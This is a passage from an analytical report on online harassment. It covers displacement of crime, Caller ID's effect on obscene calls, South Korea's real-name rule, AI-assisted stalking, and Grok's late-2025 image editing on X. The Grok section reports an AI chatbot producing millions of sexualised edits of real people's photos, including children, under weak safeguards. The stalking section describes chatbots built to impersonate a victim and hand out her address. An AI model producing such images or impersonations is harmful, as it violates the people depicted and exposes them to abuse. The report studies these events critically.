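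Later reviews mostly agree. Meta-analyses of police operations, by Bowers and colleagues in 2011 and Braga and colleagues in 2012, found diffusion at least as likely as displacement. Because offenders might travel beyond the few streets that most studies cover, a 2014 meta-analysis looked at larger areas. It found 43 studies and could combine 20 of them. Crime fell significantly in the treated areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

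None of this rules out unmeasured displacement. Many of the evaluations had weak designs, and most followed crime for less than two years. Clarke and Weisburd cite the criminologist Ken Pease's argument that normal variation in crime rates would hide even total displacement if some burglars turned to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing. Guerette adds that offenders may switch to offences that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

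### Measuring how much moved

Bowers and Shane Johnson devised the weighted displacement quotient in 2003 to compare the crime that moves with the crime that a measure prevents. Let A be the number of offences in the treated area, B the number in the area around it and C the number in a control area that the measure could not have affected. With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after it, the quotient is

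(B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

Dividing by C removes the general trend. The denominator measures how the treated area changed compared with the control, and the numerator measures the same for the surrounding area.

In the following invented example, the schools in one town ban phones during the day, and researchers count harassing messages among pupils by survey.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
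| A: schools with the ban | 200 | 150 |
| B: neighbouring schools | 100 | 150 |
| C: similar schools in a distant city | 400 | 500 |

A quarter of the messages that the ban prevented in A moved to B. Messages fell by 50 in A and rose by 50 in B, but they also rose by 25% in the distant city. At that rate, A would have gone from 200 messages to 250, and B from 100 to 125. Both ended at 150, so the ban prevented 100 messages in A and 25 of those moved to B, for a net reduction of 75. The quotient gives the same share. Its numerator is 150/500 − 100/400, or 0.05, and its denominator is 150/500 − 200/400, or −0.20, which gives −0.25.

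A quotient of −1 means displacement cancelled the gain, and anything below −1 means displacement exceeded it. A positive value means diffusion. These readings hold only if the denominator is negative. If the treated area did worse than the control, the signs reverse.

*Crime Diffusion and Displacement* (Ratcliffe and Breen, 2011) gives the same formula and uses it to show that the benefits of extra police patrols in Camden, New Jersey, spread to surrounding streets. The quotient is easy to miscalculate. For a project in Lancashire, England, Guerette reports a quotient of 0.411, but his own counts give 0.26. Both values indicate diffusion, but the correct one indicates much less.

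The result also depends on where the researcher draws the boundary of B. If B is too large, a few displaced offences are hard to detect among all the others there, and if it is too small, the displaced offences fall outside it. The quotient also has no margin of error, and where each area has only a handful of offences, chance alone can produce large values.

### What may not carry over online

A burglar far from his usual area does not know the ways out or who is likely to be watching. Criminologists therefore expect displaced crime to stay close to its old location, a pattern they call familiarity decay. Online, a person can reach a new site in seconds, but he still has to know that it exists, learn how it works, perhaps pay, and find an audience there. These obstacles may be enough to stop a pupil acting on a whim, but they are small for the regulars of a forum, who can tell one another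 where to go when it closes.

A website also has no neighbouring streets, so B is hard to define. Guerette recommends choosing places where there is a logical reason to expect displacement, and an evaluator could follow the links that users post when they leave. Some users will move to private chats or to software on their own computers, where nobody counts incidents, so harassment that moves there would look as if it had been prevented. A clean control site is just as hard to find, because people who leave the treated site may move to it.

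Copying causes a different problem. Preventing a car theft spares one car, but one person who saves a banned image model can repost it for thousands of others. On Civitai, a small group of uploaders had supplied millions of downloads. If 95% of the uploaders had given up after the ban and the rest had moved, the quotient for uploaders would have looked excellent, while most users could still have found what they wanted. Evaluators would need to count new victims and how many people saw each image, as well as accounts or files.

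Diffusion of benefits may work better online in one respect, because people who send abuse seldom know which accounts a platform is watching. A few well-publicised cases could therefore deter many more of them. In the north of England, a bus operator fitted live cameras to two of its 80 double-deckers and dummies to three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the fleet. Children knew that the cameras had caught some vandals but not which buses had them. Clarke and Weisburd call this deterrence, as distinct from discouragement, in which offenders decide that the reward no longer justifies the effort. Caller ID may have deterred obscene phone calls in New Jersey in a similar way.

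### When displacement should be large

Guerette expects displacement to depend on how motivated offenders are, how well they know the alternatives and how close those alternatives are. He warns that researchers have barely tested these ideas, but the ideas fit the older cases fairly well.

Career offenders and people who offend for money or to feed an addiction should be the most persistent. A man who sells fake nudes will probably look for another payment service when one drops him. Guerette expects people who act from anger or other emotions to stop more often once their situation changes. A former partner whose grudge lasts for months may be an exception.

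Displacement should also be larger when a close substitute is available. An older car was nearly as good as a new one to a British joyrider. Motorcycle thieves in West Germany had no such substitute, and Clarke and Weisburd suggest that neither cars nor bicycles offered the same thrill. Someone who wants a fake nude can use another nudify app just as well, but a photo editor is a poor substitute unless he already knows how to use it.

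Measures that cover only some targets or tools leave substitutes in place, so displacement is likely when one platform or app shop acts alone, especially if its users stay in touch with one another. The pupil who had no plan the day before would probably switch if one shop removed the app and the next search result offered another. If shops, search engines and advertisers all dropped such apps, he would need a friend to send him a link.

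## Caller ID, obscene phone calls and real-name rules

Removing an app from app stores and search results makes an offence harder to commit. Another approach makes offenders easier to identify without making the offence itself any harder. The closest precedent is the obscene phone call, which was easy to make anonymously until new exchange equipment let phone companies reveal the caller's number.

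*Deterring Obscene Phone Callers* (Clarke, 1990) describes how common and upsetting these calls were. In the British Crime Survey, 10% of women had received at least one in the previous year, and a Gallup poll found that their victims were slightly more worried, upset and frightened than victims of burglary or robbery. The caller ran almost no risk. To identify him, the phone company had to attach a device called a trap to the victim's line to record every incoming number, and she had to keep a log of the calls. In October 1967, customers of the Bell system reported 52,334 abusive calls, of which 78 led to convictions, about one in 670.

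### The New Jersey study

New Jersey Bell, the state's main phone company, was the first to offer Caller ID and Call Trace. Caller ID showed the number of an incoming call on a unit that cost about $70, plus $6.50 a month. Call Trace needed no equipment. After an unwanted call, the customer dialled a code, and for $1 the company recorded the number, which it would release only to the authorities.

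The company began a trial of Caller ID with about 200,000 customers in Hudson County at the end of 1987. Fewer than 1% subscribed in the first six months, yet requests for traps fell by a third compared with a similar period a year earlier, while they rose by more than half in the rest of the state.

A man dialling one number at random had less than a 1% chance of reaching someone with Caller ID. If 1% of people had it and he dialled 20 numbers, his chance of reaching at least one of them would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. That is a real risk for a habitual caller but a small one for anyone else. If Caller ID did cause the fall in obscene calls, it probably did so mostly because callers did not know who had it, much as children in the north of England did not know which buses had cameras.

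Clarke did not accept the trial as proof. People also requested traps because of pranks, threats and silent calls, so the fall in requests might have had little to do with obscene calls. Callers might lose their fear once they realised how few people had the device, as British drivers did some time after the breathalyser arrived. The increase elsewhere could mean that callers had turned to victims outside the county. Phone company staff might also have started selling Caller ID to people for whom they would once have arranged a trap.

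He therefore looked at the whole state once the services had spread. By the summer of 1989 they were available in 57 exchange areas with about 1.6 million customers, roughly half the company's total, but not in the other 155. He compared June to September 1989 with the same months of 1988. In the 57 areas, traps fell by about 70%, while cases based on Call Trace rose from about 10 a month to about 300. Traps and Call Trace cases combined fell by at least 25%, against about 4% in the areas without the services. Six of the 57 areas already had the technology in 1988, so the comparison slightly understates any effect.

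These figures made it less likely that the Hudson County result came from novelty alone. Clarke also thought they ruled out displacement, since complaints had not risen in the areas without the technology. That conclusion is a little too strong, because he had to use the same 155 areas both as the control and as the place where displaced calls would turn up. If complaints had been falling by 10% statewide for some other reason, a modest number of displaced calls could have gone unnoticed. He also tested only for movement to other areas, so his data would not have shown a caller who switched to writing letters or following women.

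Doubt remained about how the company handled complaints. A Call Trace case was not equivalent to a trap, because the police had to open the case and usually wanted three to five successful traces first. A woman who would have had a trap in 1988 might have had no case in 1989 after receiving the same calls. Customers used Call Trace 23,728 times in October 1989, about 80 times the number of cases in a typical month that summer. Some probably traced one call and waited to see whether the man rang again. Others may have read his number off the display and told him to stop. Calls handled in either way did not appear in the complaint figures.

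Clarke also compared the reasons people gave for requesting traps, using 352 cases from areas with the technology and 359 from areas without it. The mix was about the same in both, with obscene calls making up about 15% overall and silent calls about 34%. He suggested the technology might have deterred every kind of call equally, but the mix would also have stayed the same if the calls had continued and only the complaint procedure had changed.

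Clarke concluded that only a survey of customers in areas with and without the services could show whether people were getting fewer calls. He thought the services might be worthwhile even if the number of calls had not fallen, because victims could now do something themselves about the calls.

### Evidence from Britain

BT, Britain's largest phone company, announced in February 1995 that reports of malicious calls had fallen by 20%, according to CJM's *Malicious callers get the message* (1995), a criminal justice magazine article. BT credited its version of Caller ID and a free service, 1471, that gave the number of the last caller. People dialled 1471 nearly three million times a day, so British callers faced a much higher risk of being identified than callers in Hudson County had.

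BT said that reports began to fall as soon as it announced the services, months before customers could use them. Callers may have reacted to the publicity, or reports may already have been falling. BT, which was selling one of the services, offered no comparison area that would show which explanation was right.

A Home Office review by Buck, Chatterton and Pease, published the same year, covered four surveys from 1982 to 1992. Between 7% and 10% of women received at least one obscene call a year, and young women who were single, separated or divorced received the most. The 1992 survey also covered threatening and other offensive calls, which roughly doubled the share of women affected. Its estimated total for 1991 was more than 30 million calls. All four surveys came before the new services, so they could not show whether the services worked.

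A minority of victims received most of the calls, and most callers probably knew the woman they rang, which helps to explain why tracing might work. A man who rings the same person repeatedly gives her many chances to trace him. However, if he knows her well, he may also know whether she has Caller ID. A service such as Call Trace has the advantage of working on every line.

Callers could avoid identification from the start. In Britain they could withhold their number by dialling 141, and the Home Office researchers expected this to limit the effect. BT replied that it could still trace those calls for the police, and that about 2,500 malicious callers had been prosecuted or cautioned since 1992. In the United States, *The Great Caller ID Debate* (Prodromou, 1990) records a 1990 forum at MIT where the engineer Francis Collins said that Bell Atlantic, New Jersey Bell's parent company, had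 itself recommended at least six ways round Caller ID, all at extra cost. Collins also objected that the technology identifies a phone line and not the person using it.

Internet calling later made it cheap to display a false number, and voice cloning can now disguise the speaker as well. The New Jersey figures end in 1989 and BT's in early 1995, so neither shows whether the effect lasted. In the inequality, a false number pushes *p*, the chance of being caught, back towards its old level. It can also direct the blame at the number's real owner.

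### South Korea's identity checks

From July 2007 until August 2012, people who wanted to post on the largest South Korean websites had to prove who they were. The government introduced the rule after several incidents around 2005 in which internet users exposed and abused individuals. It first applied to portals and video sites with at least 300,000 daily users and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 it was extended to any site with at least 100,000. The number of sites it covered rose from 35 in 2007 to 153 in 2009.

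Users usually verified their identity through a credit-rating agency, using their name and national registration number. On most sites, other readers still saw only a nickname. The rule resembled Call Trace, which gave the caller's number to the authorities and not to the person called. But Call Trace recorded a number only after a complaint, while South Korean sites collected everyone's identity in advance.

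The regulator's own figures suggest that very little changed. Malicious comments fell from 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008, a relative drop of about 6%, according to *South Korea* (2012), a report on the international news site Global Voices. The figures have no comparison group.

Cho and Kim (2012) used a better design in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*. They collected posts from a large portal's political forum, where people used nicknames, and from a newspaper forum that already displayed real names. They counted the posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the rule began, and did the same for the previous summer.

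| Share of posts with swear words | First 60 days | Next 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, 2007 (rule begins between the two periods) | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| Nickname forum, 2006 | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 (rule begins between the two periods) | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Real-name forum, 2006 | 6.9% | 5.2% |

Swearing on the nickname forum fell by about 1.5 percentage points in 2007, after rising by 0.7 points over the same months of 2006. Swearing on the real-name forum, where the rule should have made little difference, did not change in 2007. Cho and Kim also report that slanderous expressions on the nickname forum fell from 31.2% to 22.7%, but the post counts in the same table give about 27.7% after the rule, which would make the fall less than half as large.

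It is less clear that individual posters became more polite. Of 199 people who had sworn on the nickname forum in the month before the rule, 32% swore again in the month after it. The figure was 30% for those who had sworn in July 2006. The total may have fallen because different people were posting or because the same people posted different amounts.

*An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system* (Woo, Nah and Choi, 2010), a before-and-after study of another portal, also found a partial effect. Slander and swearing decreased in replies to abusive posts, but did not decrease in original posts, and neither did unprovoked abuse in replies. The rule may therefore have discouraged retaliation more than unprovoked abuse. Users also wrote fewer posts and replies and deleted more of them. According to Cho and Kim, the study covered only ten days on each side of the change.

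By April 2012 the regulator had announced that it would abandon the rule, and some news sites had already stopped checking identities. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, compared 13,219 political comments on 26 sites during an election campaign. On the five sites that still checked identities, 18.1% of comments contained abusive words, against 11.5% on the others.

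This does not show that identity checks cause abuse. Sites chose whether to keep checking, and people who wrote ten or more comments produced 48% of the comments on sites with checks, compared with 21% elsewhere. Cho and Kwon suggest that the inconvenience drives away casual commenters and leaves the committed partisans. That explanation is uncertain, because Woo and colleagues had found the opposite shift in 2007, towards people who posted less often.

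Cho and Kwon found abusive words in 10.7% of comments from people who logged in with a social media account, which displayed their profile beside the comment, and in 17.0% of other comments. People who intended to be civil may have been more willing to show their profile, but the result also fits Nagin's account of deterrence. Someone who swore at a politician was unlikely to get a police record, while his friends could soon see a comment linked to his profile.

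All these studies counted abusive words, mostly in political arguments. None surveyed victims about whether anyone was still harassing them, and counting abusive words can miss a threat or a humiliating picture. Their evidence is therefore only loosely relevant to the pupil with the nudify app.

### Why the court struck the rule down

An online news company and three users who had been unable to comment anonymously challenged the rule. On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously declared it unconstitutional. The judges accepted the rule's aim of preventing abuse and helping victims find out who had harmed them, but objected to its means.

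The court held that police could usually trace offenders afterwards through internet addresses, and that sites could remove unlawful posts or block them temporarily. It said the rule, which instead required everyone who wanted to post to identify themselves, "treats citizens as if they are all potential wrongdoers". Sites had to keep each identity until six months after the post came down, or indefinitely if it stayed up, which increased the risk of leaks. Foreigners and Koreans abroad without a registration number could not post at all.

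The judges also found little benefit to weigh against these harms. They cited research submitted by the regulator, which contained no evidence of a significant fall in abusive posts, and noted that users were moving to foreign sites. In 2009, Google had refused to verify YouTube users and had switched off uploads and comments for South Korea, as Global Voices reported, but users could restore both by changing their country setting. The rule also did not cover social networks, which were growing quickly. Displacement was therefore easier for abusive users than it had been for callers in New Jersey, who could hardly change phone company to find victims without Call Trace.

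South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down a separate identity-check requirement for election periods in 2021, but in December 2022 it upheld checks on the message boards of public institutions by five votes to four, as Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. The country has relied on criminal law and arrests to combat sexual deepfakes.

### Who pays for lost anonymity

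People who need protection from harassers often also need to hide from them. Clarke noted in 1990 that if a woman in a refuge rang home, Caller ID could reveal the refuge's number to her violent husband. It could also expose unlisted numbers and discourage calls to hotlines or anonymous tips to the police. James Katz, a sociologist at Bellcore, the research company that had developed the service, told the MIT forum that the person receiving the call also had a right to privacy and was entitled to know who was entering her home.

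One compromise let callers block the display of their number. New Jersey Bell objected that this would cost $9 million to $15 million and weaken the deterrent. In November 1989 Pennsylvania's regulator ordered blocking for customers at particular risk, such as women in refuges. Katz mentioned a refinement that would let recipients refuse any call with a hidden number. A refuge could then hide its number, and a woman harassed by anonymous calls could refuse them, although she might also miss a call from a friend in the refuge.

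Clarke's more radical option was to offer Call Trace alone. Victims could still have a caller identified, but a violent husband could not read his wife's new number off a screen. Clarke reported that the phone companies resisted this because Caller ID earned money and customers wanted it.

The same choice has returned online. In February 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called for a real-name requirement on the internet. Reuter (2026) argued in *Eine Klarnamenpflicht schadet der Demokratie*, a commentary on a German digital-rights site, that this would make life worse for many people. Five months later the Australian state of Victoria proposed letting a tribunal order platforms to identify anonymous users accused of vilification, an approach closer to Call Trace. Stan (2026) reported in *Victoria proposes forcing social media platforms to unmask anonymous accounts* that Victoria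 would be the first Australian state to do so.

An order to identify a user after a complaint spares everyone else from registering, but it can only reveal information the platform already holds. If platforms must hold reliable identities so that such orders work, much of the burden of the South Korean rule returns. It also matters who decides on the order. South Korean sites had to hand over a user's details when someone sued for libel, according to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, a comparison of South Korea, China and Facebook. An abusive man could try to use a rule like that to identify a woman who had written about him under a nickname, and her main protection would be a tribunal that examined his claim first.

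## Stalking with chatbots, cloned voices and automated accounts

Every obscene call took the caller some time and carried some risk, as did other sustained harassment. Someone who threatened a woman for months had to write the threats, and someone who posed as her had to imitate her well enough to fool people. AI software can now do much of this work by writing messages, keeping up conversations under a false name and speaking in a copy of someone's voice.

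Researchers define cyberstalking as repeated, unwanted electronic pursuit that frightens or distresses the victim. *Cyberstalking perpetrators and their methods* (Weekes et al., 2025) reviewed 80 articles and found that the most common method was repeated contact by email, text or social media. Stalkers also broke into victims' accounts, tracked their location and posed as them online.

### The cost of persistence

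Sending repeated messages took little effort even before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Between December 2021 and July 2022, a man in Fresno, California, sent hundreds of abusive messages to a campaigner against gun violence whose daughter had died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. If he sent 300, that would be little more than one a day. A judge gave him 12 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fresno Man Sentenced to Prison for Cyberstalking the Father of a Parkland Victim*. Another man stalked a former schoolmate for 18 months before his arrest in 2018 and was sentenced to 70 months, according to the department's *Florida Man Sentenced for Extensive Cyberstalking and Threats Campaign*.

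AI saves very little time for someone determined to write threats. It saves more in conversation, because each reply has to fit what the other person has just written. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a man poses as a woman online and spends 15 minutes on each stranger who answers. Forty strangers would take him 10 hours, and 400 would take 100. If he could set up a chatbot in two hours, he would spend two hours in either case, so the chatbot would save him time only if he expected more than eight conversations.

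Unlike a nudify app, a chatbot is unlikely to draw many new people into harassment. It is little help in sending a single threat but makes it much easier to keep harassing people, so its main effect may be longer campaigns and more victims per offender. Counting only offenders would miss these changes.

Some stalkers may not want software to contact their victims for them. Weekes et al. list attempts to win back a partner among the common motives, along with revenge, control and the wish to start a relationship. A man who wants his former partner back wants her to answer him, so software that writes to her in his place gives him little of what he wants. A stalker who wants revenge can more easily leave the harassment to software.

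### James Florence's chatbots

James Florence, an IT worker from Plymouth, Massachusetts, harassed women he knew for about 16 years. He used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms against more than a dozen women, two of whom were minors when he began, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced* (2025). In April 2025 he pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. On 23 July a federal judge sentenced him to nine years in prison and ten years of supervised release.

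Florence admitted the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), which dates his methods precisely enough to show when he began using AI.

| Period | What he did | What he used |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | Sent anonymous messages to a girl of about 15, then took over her accounts | Free accounts and access to hers |
| 2011–2013 | Set up profiles in women's names, with their faces on other women's bodies, and added one victim's classmates as friends | Free accounts and edited photographs |
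| 2017 | Posted an advert for casual sex as if another woman had written it | A classified-ads site |
| 2023–2024 | Published the same woman's home address, contact details and altered pictures | At least 30 accounts over the whole campaign against her |
| September 2023–July 2024 | Built at least three chatbots that posed as her | Two chatbot platforms |

The advert and the chatbots were both meant to send strangers to one woman. Florence would have had to pose as her to reply to anyone who answered the advert. The chatbots had her personal and professional details and could reply without him. If a user asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address and suggest a visit.

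AI was incidental to the campaign as a whole, since Florence had been hacking, impersonating and humiliating women for 15 years before he built a chatbot. It was convenient for making the fake pictures. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the plea agreement, it said he had used generative AI to make pornographic images of his victims, but it later described the thousands of images as AI-generated or photoshopped, without saying how many were of each kind. AI was close to necessary for the chatbots, because a false version of the woman that can talk to any number of strangers at any hour requires either software or a team of impostors.

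It is less clear how much the chatbots added to her suffering. Strangers threatened to send fake pictures to her colleagues and students unless she provided real ones, but according to the agreed facts, those threats stemmed from material Florence had posted by February 2023, months before the first chatbot. She kept receiving dozens of distressing messages, emails and calls, some as late as August 2024. Prosecutors did not say how many came from people who had talked to a chatbot.

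Florence's earlier record is an unusually good baseline, and it supports the claim that AI adds little, at least for someone like him. He had worked at a research laboratory for ten years, knew how to hide his identity and was willing to spend years stalking. His case provides no evidence about people without that skill or patience.

Florence's arrest in September 2024 did not stop the harassment. Some of the accounts he had created in victims' names were still public the following February, and many of the women were still hearing from strangers when the judge sentenced him. Imprisoning a burglar stops his burglaries, but Florence had already passed his victims' details to other people, who could keep contacting them. A chatbot left running could also continue the harassment after an arrest.

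### Two cases from 2026

In March 2026 a 25-year-old Florida man began telling ChatGPT about his recent break-up, and his messages soon turned into threats to rape and kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *USA Today*. He pleaded guilty in August; Colton's *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (2026) also reports the plea. The charges were aggravated stalking, written death threats and unlawful use of a phone. He received eight years' probation, with no prison term and no felony conviction on his record.

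AI was incidental to the stalking. The man pursued the woman by phone, text and social media, sometimes hiding his number with apps that generate phone numbers. The officer who read the ChatGPT material saw only the man's side of it, so the file does not show whether the replies calmed or encouraged him.

OpenAI acted more like a guardian. A team at the company can review conversations in which a user may be planning to hurt someone, and in serious cases the company can alert the police. In this case, officers checked on the woman and found that she had saved many of his threats as screenshots. IT之家 adds that OpenAI still rarely reports users on its own initiative. This protection also depends on a company reading conversations that people believe are private.

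In the second case, which is still an accusation, federal prosecutors say a New York man harassed a college student in Georgia for months with fake social media accounts, racist messages and AI-generated nudes (CBS News, *New York man accused of harassing Georgia student with AI-generated nudes*, 2026). If that is right, AI saved him the work of faking the pictures, but the accounts and insults needed no special software. The local station WSB-TV nevertheless called the whole scheme "AI-fueled" in its headline, *Man indicted in AI-fueled cyberstalking scheme targeting Georgia college student* (2026).

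### Voices, emergency calls and crowds

Prosecutors said Florence's chatbots could talk by text or voice, though not necessarily in the victim's own voice. Software can clone a person's voice from recordings, which would remove most of the skill needed to impersonate them by phone. A mother who would ignore a strange text might believe a call that sounds like her daughter.

AI reduces the risk of making a false emergency call more than the effort. In swatting, a caller reports an invented shooting or hostage-taking so that armed police go to the victim's home. The call takes minutes, so AI saves the caller very little labour. He has more reason to worry that the emergency service records his voice. A synthetic voice would remove that evidence, although investigators could still trace the line or account he used. In the inequality, *E* hardly changes and *p* falls.

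Coordinated abuse used to require a harasser to recruit other people and keep them interested, and any of them might report him. Florence, for example, urged strangers to shame his victims. A harasser with fifty automated accounts needs no recruits, so he has no companions who might hold him back, and his victim may believe that fifty people hate her. But he may be easier for a platform to catch than fifty real people, because accounts under one person's control tend to share devices, timing or phrasing.

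### What surveys of victims can show

Reyns, Henson and Fisher (2011), in *Being Pursued Online*, adapted routine activity theory to crimes in which the offender and victim need not share a place or time. They surveyed 974 American college students, of whom 40% reported experiencing some form of cyberstalking, according to *Unsafe Online*, a later conference paper. Measures of all five factors they tested predicted victimisation: online exposure, contact with likely offenders, guardianship, attractiveness as a target and the student's own online deviance.

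*A multilevel meta-analysis of cyberstalking* (Kim, 2023) combined nearly 60 studies from 2002 to 2022, three quarters of them American. A person's history of victimisation and offending, online or offline, had the strongest link with both stalking and being stalked, followed by risk factors such as antisocial behaviour and jealousy. Protective factors, including guardianship and security, had no significant effect.

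Part of the disagreement over whether sharing personal details makes people targets probably comes from measurement. Another meta-analysis, *Online Self-Disclosure of Personal Information and Interpersonal Cybervictimization* (2026), attributes the conflicting findings to inconsistent definitions and measures.

Large estimates can be unreliable. *Assessing risky online behavior for cyberharassment and cyberstalking among university students*, a survey of 185 students in New Zealand, reported that people whose profiles listed their other social media accounts had about five times the risk of being cyberstalked. But the figure comes from logistic regression, which estimates odds rather than risk. If 15% of the students who did not list their accounts were victims, five times the odds would mean that about 47% of those who did were victims, or roughly three times the risk. The estimate is also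 based on only about 49 victims, in a sample that students joined through social media.

Listing other accounts seemed to *reduce* the risk of harassment that did not frighten the victim. The researchers had used fear to sort victims into either the stalking group or the harassment group, so whatever moved people into the first would have moved them out of the second. Nearly all the students had private profiles, which left too few public ones for a useful comparison.

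A survey taken at one time also cannot show whether a precaution came before or after the stalking. In the following invented example, a private account halves the risk of being stalked, and 60 victims switch their accounts from public to private afterwards.

| | Private account | Public account |
|---|---|---|
| Students at the start of the year | 500 | 500 |
| Students stalked during the year | 50 (10%) | 100 (20%) |
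| Students at the end, after 60 victims switch | 560 | 440 |
| Victims a survey would find at the end | 110 (20%) | 40 (9%) |

A researcher who arrived at the end of the year would conclude that private accounts double the risk.

Guerra and Ingram (2020), in *Assessing the Relationship between Lifestyle Routine Activities Theory and Online Victimization*, followed a nationally representative Dutch panel over several surveys. Victims later increased both their precautions (guardianship) and their exposure. Exposure predicted later victimisation, but guardianship did not. The study measured hacking and malware, so the result may not hold for stalking, where the offender has often picked out one person and will work around her precautions.

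These surveys mostly measure what potential victims do to protect themselves. Other guardians are harder to cover, because students cannot easily report how well a platform's staff are watching. Kim's null result is therefore evidence against relying on privacy settings, but much weaker evidence against moderators or the kind of review that OpenAI carried out. Privacy settings would have done little against Florence, since one of his victims had considered him a close friend for most of almost 20 years.

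Surveys could estimate how much stalking now involves AI, but the results would depend heavily on what they asked. If any use of a chatbot counted, the Florida case would be included, although the man did his stalking by phone. Even the total number of victims is uncertain. The New Zealand study cites a review in which estimates of cyberstalking in the general population ranged from 0.7% to 85.2%. Ngo, Seng and colleagues (2025) analysed large American surveys from 2016 and 2019, which can serve as a baseline from before these chatbots existed. Few victims can tell whether software wrote a message, so later surveys would do better to ask them what happened, such as whether strangers arrived after talking to someone or something posing as them.

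## Grok's image editing on X, opened and then restricted

Stalkers took up chatbots gradually and out of sight, so it is hard to say how much harassment the software added. The social network X provided a much clearer test at the end of 2025, when it gave users a free and very easy way to alter photographs of other people. It restricted the feature within three weeks. The number of people who might want such pictures can't have changed much in that time, and neither can the supply of other tools. The episode wasn't designed as an experiment and has no control group, but few cases come closer to showing what happens when an act suddenly becomes easier and then harder again.

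### From launch to restriction

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned X. Anyone can address Grok's X account in a reply to someone else's post, and its answer appears publicly in the same thread. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs. A stranger could now ask for a sexualised version of a woman's picture without leaving her post, and the result would appear beneath it.

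Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another that combined a rocket with a woman's undressed body. Interest in the feature surged that day, according to the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. On 9 January (8 January according to the Times) X limited image-making through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January.

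On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Mahima Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X also blocked the generation of pictures of real people in swimwear or underwear, but only in countries where such pictures are illegal.

### What the counts measured

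Conger and colleagues used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before. To estimate how many were sexual, the reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model identified images containing women, the other classified those images as sexual or not, and people checked a selection. At least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, most likely showed sexualised women.

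The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December. In a random sample of 20,000 from a total of 4.6 million images, 12,995 (65%) were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sampling error is less than one percentage point, but the definition of "sexualised" matters far more. CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in swimwear or underwear and did not check what users had asked for, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Its total can therefore include pictures of invented people and pictures that users wanted of themselves.

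CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in its sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

Computer Weekly reports that the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics gathered 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January, and that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", 81% of them women. The group's follow-up, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had dropped below 10% by 13 and 14 January. These percentages don't show how many such images there were.

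Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour over 24 hours in early January (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, Fortune).

| Who counted | Dates | What counted as sexual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised women only | At least 41%, about 1.8 million |
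| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Men, women and children, including in swimwear | 65%, about 3 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January, then 13 to 14 January | People in minimal attire | About half, then under 10% |
| Genevieve Oh | One day in early January | Suggestive or undressing images | 85%, about 6,700 an hour |

The gap between 1.8 million and 3 million comes mostly from the definitions, since the Times left out men and tried to err on the low side. Oh's figures are harder to reconcile with the others because they imply about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, while the Times' total averages about 20,000. Either she measured a quiet day or her method caught only part of the traffic. None of the four counted victims, and ten edited versions of one person's photograph would add ten images but only one victim.

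The number of sexualised images grew whichever definition is used. If half of the 311,762 earlier images were already sexualised, as in AI Forensics' first sample, that would be about 156,000. The Times' cautious figure for the following nine days is more than eleven times as large.

### Why so many people took part

Making and publishing a fake of this kind used to take several steps, as it did for the pupil with the nudify app. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that X reduced them to one public reply. On X, the pupil would not have needed the app, the copied photograph or the group chat.

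Several other things helped as well, and the dates allow a rough attempt to separate them.

Grok's safeguards were already weak before the surge. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that xAI had already let Grok produce sexual video, and that its safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. Strict filters would have prevented the surge, but their absence does not explain why it began in the last days of December.

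Moving the tool next to the photographs probably increased its use even before Musk's post. CCDH's total for 11 days is about 200,000 higher than the Times' total for the last nine of them, which would mean roughly 100,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December. The Times' average for the nine days up to 30 December was about 35,000 a day. Both totals are rounded and may come from different data, so this is only weak evidence. After Musk's post the average was about 490,000 a day.

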